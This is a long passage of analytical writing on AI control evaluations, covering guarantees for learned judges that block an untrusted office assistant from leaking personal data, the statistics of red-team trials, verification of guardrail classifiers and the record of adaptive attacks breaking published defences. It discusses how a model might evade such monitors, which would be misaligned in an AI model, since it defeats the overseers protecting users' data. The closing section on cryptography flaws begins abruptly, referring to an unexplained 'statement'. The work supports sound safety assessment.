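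- P(at least one forbidden action takes effect) ≤ min(1, *δ* + *H* × *η*)

With a target risk of 5% and 100 attempts, a margin of 0.1% raises the bound to 15%, and a margin of 0.5% raises it to 55%. At margins of 0.95% or more, the bound is 100%, which is no guarantee. The operator can compensate by calibrating to the stricter miss rate *δ*/*H* − *η*, but only if the margin is below 0.05%.

Real margins can be far larger. With the threshold fixed, Ray applied one prepared change to the text of the AgentDojo violations, and the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. With a margin of 20 points, the bound in the example reaches 100% by the fifth attempt.

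An experiment of this kind can give only a lower bound on the margin, since a better-chosen change might do more damage, but the theorem requires an upper bound. Testing can supply one only if we assume that the testers came close to finding the worst change available. The alternative is to prove something about the judge itself.

### Trying to verify the judge

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted such a proof for guardrail classifiers, which are learned judges that detect harmful text. In these classifiers, a large network called the encoder turns the text into a long list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A small final layer, the classification head, then computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

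The encoder is too complicated for current methods to verify usefully, but the head is simple. Kezins and colleagues took the points for texts known to be toxic and enclosed them in a hyper-rectangle, which is a box in many dimensions. If the box runs from *lᵢ* to *uᵢ* in dimension *i*, and the head has weights *wᵢ* and a constant *c*, then

- lowest total in the box = Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *c*

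The calculation finds the corner of the box with the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, this proves that the head flags every point in the box.

Kezins and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. They tried one box around all the texts and several smaller boxes around clusters, each with two thresholds. None of the boxes passed, because every configuration contained a point that the head would let through.

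A failed verification doesn't show that a toxic text exists at the point where it fails. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. Two toxic texts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4), and both have a total of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. An upright box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), which has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. The verification fails at that corner, although there may be no text anywhere near it. Kezins and colleagues rotated their boxes to fit the data more closely, but a box in hundreds or thousands of dimensions still contains a lot of empty space. They also say that nobody can convert such a point back into a text.

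Kezins and colleagues do have better evidence that the classifiers miss real texts. Among the 10,000 toxic texts, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. They found these misses through ordinary testing, by running the classifiers on the texts. Because the single box had to enclose all 10,000 points, these low scores alone guaranteed that the verification would fail.

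A successful verification would also have been limited to the head. It would not have checked the encoder, so a new toxic text could still have landed outside the box. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back for testing, so even a perfect certificate for that box would not have covered the other 77%.

Kezins and colleagues conclude that red-teaming cannot substitute for verification. Their results show how misleading a small test can be. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in its evaluation set but gave another toxic text a score of 0.003. A larger test found that failure, however, so the example supports more testing at least as well as it supports verification.

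The second method is statistical. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the toxic points and calculates how much of the mixture the head would flag. At the thresholds that best separated toxic from harmless texts, this was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but also raised the share of harmless texts it flagged in the evaluation set from 6% to 59%. The percentages are only as accurate as the bell curves' fit to the toxic texts that people will actually write.

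### Shields that cannot see clearly

Researchers in robotics have a similar problem. A shield for a taxiing aircraft needs the aircraft's position, which a neural network estimates from camera images, sometimes incorrectly. Even if the rules of motion are exact, the shield may apply them to the wrong position.

One response is to have the network report a set of possible positions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a conformal method to make the set large enough to include the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be acceptable from every position in the set. If the aircraft might be on the centreline or well to the left of it, the shield can forbid a left turn that would be fine from the centreline.

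Scarbro and colleagues prove safety only for an agent that always knows its true position. If each allowed action carries a risk of at most *λ*, and the shield always allows at least one action, the risk over *m* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *λ*)^*m*, which has the same form as the formula for repeated misses. For the agent with a fallible camera, they state the guarantee they want but leave proving it to future work. The difficulty is again exchangeability, because they collected the calibration images while the agent moved at random, and a shielded agent visits different places. In their simulations, requiring more confidence reduced crashes but produced larger prediction sets, so the agent more often got stuck with no permitted action.

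Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a theorem for the fallible camera. They assume the rules of motion are known exactly. They use labelled images to count how often the network gives each report for each true position of the aircraft, and they compute a confidence interval for each rate. While the aircraft moves, the shield keeps track of every probability the intervals allow for each position. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least *β* in the worst of these cases.

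They work through an example with two possible positions. Before the next report, the probability of the first position lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that is more common in the first position, where it appears between 70% and 90% of the time, than in the second, where it appears between 20% and 40% of the time. The worst case combines the lowest starting probability with the least favourable rates:

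- (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

If an action is safe only in the first position, the shield permits it when *β* is 0.5 and blocks it when *β* is 0.6.

The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence over the labelled data, that the aircraft stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (*βγ*)^*H*. Here *γ* is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the aircraft safe for one more step. In the taxiing model *γ* is 1, so with *β* at 0.95 and 20 steps the guarantee is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In simulation the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs under ordinary perception errors and in 73% under errors chosen to cause trouble. The guarantee is valid but far below these rates because it multiplies the worst-case probability across all the steps.

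All of this depends on the true error rates lying inside the measured intervals. Scarbro and Mangal designed the method to hold even if the aircraft visits some positions more often than it did during data collection, since each position has its own rates. But if the rates themselves move outside their intervals, for instance because fog makes the centreline harder to see than it was in the labelled images, the proof's premise is false even though the proof is still correct.

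The premise is harder to defend for the office assistant, because an untrusted model controls the wording of its e-mails. An interval measured on ordinary leaks may not contain the judge's miss rate on leaks that the model words itself. In the runway case, nothing adjusts the runway's appearance to fool the network, so it makes sense to speak of the network's error rate at a given position.

Measurement is therefore already part of the proof in the best guarantees for such shields. A theorem can turn a miss rate of at most *b* into a risk of at most *H* × *b* for the day, but someone has to obtain *b* by counting the judge's misses. Counting misses on leaks from ordinary mail gives a miss rate for ordinary mail, whereas a control evaluation counts misses on leaks that a red team has directed a model to get past the judge. An operator could even use the red team's attacks as the example violations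 in the conformal formula. The exchangeability assumption would then be that the deployed model attacks the way the red team did, and the certificate would fail if the model attacked better.

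## What a control evaluation estimates

A control evaluation estimates how often a shield fails against the strategies that the red team found. Suppose the red team for the office assistant spends a month looking for ways to get personal data past the learned judge, settles on its best strategy, and has the untrusted model carry it out 1,000 times. The share of runs in which personal data reaches an unapproved address estimates how often this strategy, used by this model, defeats this shield. The operator needs to know the worst-case failure probability, which is the highest probability of failure that any strategy open to the model could achieve. If *f*(*s*) is the failure probability of a strategy *s*, then

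- what the trials estimate = the largest *f*(*s*) among the strategies the red team found
- worst-case failure probability = the largest *f*(*s*) among all strategies open to the model

Every strategy the red team found is also available to the model, so the worst-case success rate is at least as high as the rate the trials estimate. This makes a bad result hard to dispute. If the best strategy found succeeds in a third of a thousand runs, the worst-case rate is at least about a third, however poorly the red team searched. A good result is ambiguous, because the shield may be strong or the red team may have missed a better strategy.

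Even a claim about one strategy needs a fixed setting. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence may stop applying when the model, a prompt or a tool changes. For example, if the operator changes the judge's threshold or gives the assistant a calendar, earlier trials without failures may no longer support the claim.

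### Four premises

To use the evaluation in place of a proof, the operator has to get from the red team's count to a limit on the worst case in deployment. That takes four premises:

- Search: no strategy open to the model would have done better in the test than the best one the red team found.
- Elicitation: the model showed its full ability in the test.
- Resemblance: the worst case in deployment is no worse than in the test.
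- Sample size: the testers ran enough trials to put a reliable upper limit on the failure probability of the strategy they found.

Each premise supplies one inequality. Let *U* be the upper limit calculated from the trials, and *F* the true failure probability of the best strategy found. Let *W* be the worst-case failure probability, which depends on the setting and on how much of its ability the model uses:

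- sample size: *F* ≤ *U*
- search: *W*(test, ability shown) ≤ *F*
- elicitation: *W*(test, full ability) ≤ *W*(test, ability shown)
- resemblance: *W*(deployment) ≤ *W*(test, full ability)

Together, the premises imply *W*(deployment) ≤ *U*. The argument is valid, so this limit holds if the premises are true. If *U* is also low enough for the intended use, the evaluation can justify the same decision as a proof. If a premise holds only approximately, its error adds to the limit. For example, if the red team's best strategy falls five percentage points short of the true best, the limit becomes *U* plus five points.

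When testers report a limit "with 95% confidence", the 95% accounts only for uncertainty from the limited sample size. Suppose an assessor sees a 5% chance that *U* is too low and a 10% chance that each of the other three premises fails. Without knowing whether these failures tend to occur together, the assessor can be sure of only 65% confidence in the conclusion.

Clymer and colleagues define a control argument as a claim that AI systems are not capable of causing a catastrophe given the control measures. An evaluation that assumes the worst about a model's intentions can still underestimate its ability. Similarly, if a homeowner hires someone who can't pick locks to try to break into the house, the failed attempt is little evidence that the house is safe from burglars who can, however hard the person tried.

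### Sampling error and search error

Suppose the red team's best strategy defeats the safeguards in 10 of 1,000 runs. Its estimated success rate is 1%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Suppose also that a strategy nobody on the red team thought of would succeed 20% of the time.

The interval describes sampling error, the difference between the observed frequency and the true failure probability of the strategy tested. More trials narrow the interval. With 1,000 failures in 100,000 runs, it runs from 0.94% to 1.06%, but the other strategy still succeeds 20% of the time. The gap of 19 percentage points is search error, which more runs of the known strategy won't reduce. The larger test may even mislead readers, because they can mistake a narrow interval for precise knowledge of the shield.

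The known strategy would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and the undiscovered one would have an 89% chance.

Software testers have a method that might seem to measure search error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) compares testing to discovering species. A biologist who keeps catching new species of insect has probably not seen most of the species in the forest. The Good–Turing estimator puts the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species at roughly the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of insects caught. If ten kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 500 attacks on a shield, the chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is about 2%.

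This estimate helps testers decide when to stop, but it applies only to the next attack from the same source. A biologist who sets traps only on the ground can reach a very low estimate without catching anything that lives in the treetops. If the deployed model would look for weaknesses where the red team did not, the estimate puts no limit on what the model would find.

### How many clean trials are enough

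Sample size is the easiest premise to check, because it is mostly arithmetic. If a strategy fails the safeguards with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

- upper limit after *n* clean trials = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is known as the rule of three.

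| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit.

If an operator accepts a total risk of 0.1% and the model could make 100 forbidden attempts, each attempt must have at most about a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. Supporting that limit takes 300,000 trials in which no forbidden attempt succeeds.

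For a known attack, some methods can measure a small probability more efficiently than direct testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make a similar but less safe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. But the estimate is for a given query. In the example above, the method would help to estimate the 1%, but it would not reveal the strategy that succeeds 20% of the time.

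### The evidential ceiling

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses to work out how far a clean result should change someone's mind, which an upper limit doesn't show. Under the first, the system has an elevated failure rate, say 0.1%, and under the second, the rate is half that. After a clean result, the odds of elevated risk should be multiplied by the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

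With 520 clean trials this factor is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds that the risk is elevated would still put the chance at 44%. The estimate changes little because a clean result was likely whether or not the risk is elevated. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean trials would reduce the chance from 50% to about 7%.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For someone arguing that a system is safe, the best result is no failures, so the ceiling is how much that result would change the odds at the largest number of trials the budget allows. Rescoring or aggregating the results afterwards cannot raise it. Even 100,000 independent trials with no failures cannot halve the odds of elevated risk if the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare,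 Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger test.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. A regulator might consider deploying an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, that regulator should want evidence that favors safety by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean trials if elevated risk means a rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%. These figures are somewhat demanding because they are for distinguishing the elevated rate from half that rate. Distinguishing it from zero takes about half as many trials, but the number still grows tenfold with each tenfold drop in the rate.

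If the red team gets personal data past the judge and can do it again, the shield has a hole. However long the red team goes without succeeding, the shield could still have a hole that nobody has found.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

All these numbers depend on the assumption that trials are independent. An expert who sends a hundred probes to a shield uses what they learn from each one to choose the next, so the probes are not independent. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. Another trial requires a different operator or random seed, and nothing may carry over from the earlier attempt.

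This changes the arithmetic drastically. Three clean campaigns of a hundred probes each are 3 trials and not 300. The exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, so the testers can't exclude the possibility that more than half of such campaigns would break the shield. Counting the probes instead would have given a limit of 1%. (The 1,000 runs of one fixed strategy, in the earlier example, can be 1,000 independent trials of *that strategy*. They are still the product of a single search.)

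A few campaigns can nevertheless provide strong evidence if they are good at telling a weak shield from an acceptable one. Kaur's formula, which was written with models in mind, works for shields too. It uses two elicitation rates:

- *q*₁ = the probability that a campaign produces a failure if the shield is weak
- *q*₀ = the probability that a campaign produces a failure if the shield is acceptable

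After *n* independent campaigns without a failure, the odds that the shield is weak change by the factor

- [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

If campaigns break 90% of weak shields and 10% of acceptable ones, each campaign that fails to break a shield divides the odds that the shield is weak by nine, and two divide them by 81. With a fixed set of prompts, on which weak shields fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to provide as much evidence as one such campaign.

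A high success rate against weak shields isn't enough to make a clean result informative. Suppose the red team is so persistent that it breaks 90% of weak shields and 85% of acceptable ones. When it fails to break a shield, it has probably failed by chance. Five clean campaigns by this team are weaker evidence that a shield is acceptable than one by the team in the previous example. If the two rates are equal, a clean result is no evidence either way. For this reason Kaur criticises reports that give only an attack success rate.

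The formula is also very sensitive to *q*₁. With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 10%, three clean campaigns divide the odds by 729. If the red team breaks only 30% of weak shields, they divide the odds by about two. The clean results would look the same in both cases, so testers have to measure *q*₁ separately with a positive control, which is a reference model or planted flaw known to have the property they are looking for. *q*₀ is harder to estimate because it requires systems already known to be acceptable, but an upper limit is enough for a cautious calculation.

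### Trials that resemble one another

Automated tests have a milder form of the same problem. A test set of 1,000 attacks may consist of 40 templates with 25 variations each, and a judge that catches one variation will probably catch its siblings. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

- effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, so the 1,000 attacks carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. By the rule of three, the upper limit after a clean run rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the reported limit from a statistical model of the correlation.

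People can easily lose track of what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in 2023. Out of 328 prompts, 4 led to a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt (95% interval: 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the rate per response, which is what users would encounter.

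AI red teams make it easy to repeat a campaign, but the repetitions may not be independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong answer. If twenty copies of one model each attack the shield from a fresh start, they may all overlook the same weakness, in which case twenty campaigns without a successful attack would be little more evidence of safety than one.

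### Limits known from aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced the problem of sample size long before anyone tested AI agents. Rules for civil aircraft called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Widely used AI agents need similarly low failure rates. If a million assistants each made one forbidden attempt a day, a shield that missed one attempt in a million would fail about once a day.

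Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of failure-free operation shows about software. If the assessor has no other information, the answer is simple:

- P(no failure in the next *t* hours | no failure in the first *t*₀ hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would already have to have watched it run for a billion hours without a failure.

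Prior beliefs can fill the gap, but only if they are already close to the conclusion. In one of their examples, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An assessor who accepts the software after a clean test must have given it about a 46% chance beforehand, so the test raised that estimate by only about four percentage points.

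The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a direct test would take. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also described an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to test each, could meet the same standard in 16 days. Shields can also benefit from fast testing. If a trial takes ten seconds and 1,000 run in parallel, three million trials take about eight hours, so an operator can test a fixed strategy to a standard that was out of reach for flight software in 1993. But if each campaign occupies a team for a month,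 even the 300 campaigns needed for a 1% limit would take that team 25 years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Doubts about the test itself then become more important, such as whether the software that decides if a run has failed is correct. For the office assistant, a scorer that doesn't recognise an obliquely worded leak will record a miss as a clean trial, and running three million trials won't correct the error. Littlewood and Strigini also held that what an assessor can support depends on the system and the available evidence, rejecting a common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit of around one failure in 10,000 uses on what anyone can demonstrate. British guidelines for nuclear power did contain such a limit, which barred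 claims of a failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

Finding and fixing failures doesn't remove the need for trials. After a repair, the earlier trials tested a system that no longer exists, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Returns also diminish, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the software's average time to failure by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

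One comparison with aircraft is misleading, though, because the rate at which a weakness shows up in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often a model that knows about it could exploit it. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fault like that hardly matters in a flight computer, where the weather would trigger it only by chance, but an untrusted model might search for it.

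### Combining trials with prior evidence

If trials alone provide too little evidence, an assessor can add evidence from other sources. The usual Bayesian approach starts with a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every range of possible failure rates. Few people have beliefs that detailed, and when the test contains no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal". The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement is least favourable to the claim.

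Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let *c* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and let *p* be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* clean trials,

- confidence that the rate is at most *p* ≥ *c*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*c*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

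The least favourable prior puts all its probability on two rates, one that barely meets the goal and one just above *p*, where a system that is too dangerous is hardest to detect with a test.

Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles without a fatality would support 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. The answer is 275 million by standard statistics. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

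The same formula applies to a shield. Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 0.1% and the engineering goal is 0.001%. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, about 755 clean trials are enough for 95% confidence in the claim. With 10% prior confidence, it takes about 5,200. The rule of three gives 3,000, so good prior evidence can cut the testing by three quarters. But no number of clean trials will support a limit lower than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the system is better than that.

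The method's conservatism also depends on its assumption that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow the assessor some doubt about independence. In their examples, if the assessor sees a 5% chance that successive trial outcomes are positively correlated, confidence rises at first as clean trials accumulate but eventually falls towards zero.

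A spotless result from a very large automated test is a reason to inspect the test. Suppose an assessor gives an 80% chance that a shield is good and misses one leak in 100,000, a 19% chance that it is bad and misses one in 100, and a 1% chance that it is bad but the scorer never detects a leak. After 1,000 clean trials, the assessor should be about 99% confident that the shield is good. After a million, that confidence should be below 1%, because even a good shield should have failed about ten times by then, so a perfect record is much more likely to come from a broken scorer.

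Each failure increases the number of trials needed. With independent trials and no prior evidence, supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate takes 299 trials if none fails and 473 if one does. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds the same pattern in conservative Bayesian inference. It also finds that testing is futile for an assessor who begins with too little confidence, because further failure-free results will eventually reduce that confidence.

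### What a prior for a shield would rest on

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that prior confidence in self-driving cars could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify, such as one that brings the car to a stop. The strength of that confidence should depend on what proportion of similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) adds successful operation in other environments and the quality of the development process as grounds for prior confidence. It also warns that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, so one that is cautious about the failure rate may not be cautious about the chance of getting through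 next year without a failure.

A proof that the address lookup works would be good prior evidence for that part of the office assistant's shield, and could make an assessor very confident in it. However, Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The learned judge has no such proof, so an assessor's prior for it would have to come mainly from a track record.

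A track record supports less confidence than people tend to expect. If a development method has produced *n* successes in *n* attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful shields, that is 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the next one isn't good enough. The calculation also assumes that the new shield's situation is comparable to the earlier ones. But the earlier shields faced earlier models, and a shield that held against a less capable attacker may not be a relevant precedent. It is also unclear what counts as a success, since a shield without known failures may have guarded a model that never tried to get past it.

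The formula has a more basic problem here. It takes (1 − *p*)^*n* as the chance of *n* clean trials, which is right only if every trial fails with probability *p*, the failure rate in the claim. This is roughly true on the road, because test miles and later miles come from similar traffic. In a control evaluation, *p* is the worst-case failure probability, but the trials use the strategies that the red team found. If the red team's strategy never works but one it missed works 20% of the time, every trial will be clean, however many are run. The formula would count each one as further evidence against a 20% failure rate, although the trials have no bearing on it.

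To apply conservative Bayesian inference to the worst case, an assessor needs evidence about the red team as well as the shield. The evidence about the red team is how often similar teams, working with models of similar ability, have found weaknesses that were known to be there.

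## Whether the red team searches as well as the model could

The search premise requires that no strategy open to the model would do better than the best one the red team found. An assessor can't check this directly, because any better strategy would be one the red team missed. The assessor has to judge how well the red team searches instead, and estimate how much it is likely to have missed.

### Strength is relative to the model

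A red team is strong enough if it searches for ways around the safeguards at least as well as the model it stands in for. A team that is strong enough for one year's model can therefore be too weak for the next year's. How well a team searches depends on its skill, its knowledge of the safeguards, how many attempts it gets, and how much time and computing power it has.

An operator can make up for some lack of skill in the red team by giving it more knowledge and more attempts than the deployed model would have. The red team for the office assistant can read the shield's code, see the threshold and get the judge's score for every e-mail the shield blocks. The deployed assistant would have to guess most of this. The team can also start again after each failure, while an assistant caught sending out medical records may be shut down before it can try again. These advantages are likely to make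 the test harder on the shield than deployment.

A simple model shows how much they can offset. Suppose each fresh idea has an independent probability *r* of hitting on the shield's weakness. After *k* ideas,

- P(weakness found) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

If *r*, the chance that a single idea finds the weakness, is 10% for the deployed model, the model has a 95% chance of finding it within 29 ideas. A red team with an *r* of 1% needs about 300 ideas for the same chance, which a patient operator can allow, but a team with an *r* of one in a million needs about three million.

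The model's time and computing power are harder for a red team to match. A popular assistant may run in thousands of offices for a year, and any copy could look for a weakness. A red team usually has a few people and a few weeks, although it can run many AI attackers at once.

Skill is the hardest to supply. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, set language models to attack one another in more than 600 pairings, with each attacker trying to get its target to comply with harmful requests. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that any attacker of fixed ability, such as a human, will do worse and worse against future models. (The forecast represents a human by a score of about 90% on a test of academic knowledge,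 which is a crude measure of ingenuity.)

In a control evaluation the target is the shield, so the result carries over only by analogy. But it suggests that a fall in successful attacks could be misread as a gain in safety. If the operator rebuilds the judge on a more capable model each year and keeps the same red team, the team will probably break it less often each year. The deployed model is also becoming more capable, so the shield may be no safer against it. The obvious remedy is to have the untrusted model search for attacks under human direction, but this works only if the model really tries.

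### Defences that passed their own tests

Image recognition research has a long record of searches that missed attacks. In 2013 two groups showed that altering a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Developers proposed many defences. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), these usually worked against the known attacks until a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakened them.

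In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the schemes they studied for detecting such pictures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences whose developers claimed they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. All nine had been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Six failed completely and one failed partially. The two that held up better still classified only 47% and 15% of the pictures correctly under attack.

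Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although almost all of these had passed an adaptive test. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried.

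The developers had complete knowledge of their defences, unlimited attempts and all the necessary tools. Their tests failed because they had not adapted the attacks carefully enough, often reusing one that had worked against an earlier defence. So a red team may still search poorly even if the operator gives it the source code and unlimited attempts.

The pattern continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Well-resourced adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

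Seven out of nine is a fairer failure rate for defences in general than thirteen out of thirteen, because Athalye and colleagues included every accepted defence that met their criteria, while Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas. It also comes close to measuring how often a safeguard that passed its developers' tests turns out to be weak, which is what an operator wants to know. The rate for shields could be quite different, because an attacker with a copy of an image classifier can calculate which pixels to change, while an office assistant would have no copy of the judge. Still, the record is bad enough that a shield's developers should have to show that their own search was better.

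### Proofs that hold for small changes

Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR defences that came with proofs. Such defences have certified robustness, which for a classifier *f* and a picture *x* means:

- *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*

Like the theorem about the water tank, this guarantee covers every case within its scope, including attacks that nobody has invented. Inside the radius *ε*, it holds whether or not the red team searches as well as the model could.

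Brau and colleagues explain a cheap way to obtain such a radius. A network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose its designers have built it so that moving the picture by a distance *d* can move the list of scores by at most *L* × *d*. *L* is called the Lipschitz constant. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin *M*, then

- certified radius = *M* / (√2 × *L*)

The √2 is there because one change to the picture can both lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's. If *L* is 1 and the lead is 3 points, no change smaller than about 2.1 can alter the answer.

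In practice the radii are small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used a different method, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures within a radius of 0.5. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of the usual size, alters each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 255. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that the same method certified 37% at a radius of 1, 19% at 2 and 9% at 3.5. A newer method in that paper did better at every radius, but its percentages also fell as the radius grew.

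A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about a picture and has a certificate for it, the network will also be confidently wrong about everything near that picture. *Position* (2025) warns that a picture an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate too, so users who don't know this may feel safer than they are.

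A certificate for the office assistant's judge would be valuable because it could put an upper bound on how much the miss rate can rise when an adversary alters the text. Ray's theorem requires such a bound, and testing can't provide one. But the bound would cover only alterations within the radius. An assistant could disclose someone's illness by writing an entirely different e-mail, and it's hard to see what measure of distance would place all the e-mails that reveal the illness close together. The operator would therefore still depend on the red team for everything beyond small edits.

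### When the attackers suddenly improve

Cryptographers have relied on failed attacks as evidence of security for much longer. A few ciphers have unconditional proofs of secrecy, but people trust most ciphers because experts have spent decades trying and failing to break them or to solve the mathematical problems behind them.

The statement also reported a failure of that method. While testing unreleased models, each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", the companies said. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The US National Security Agency nevertheless called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according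 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

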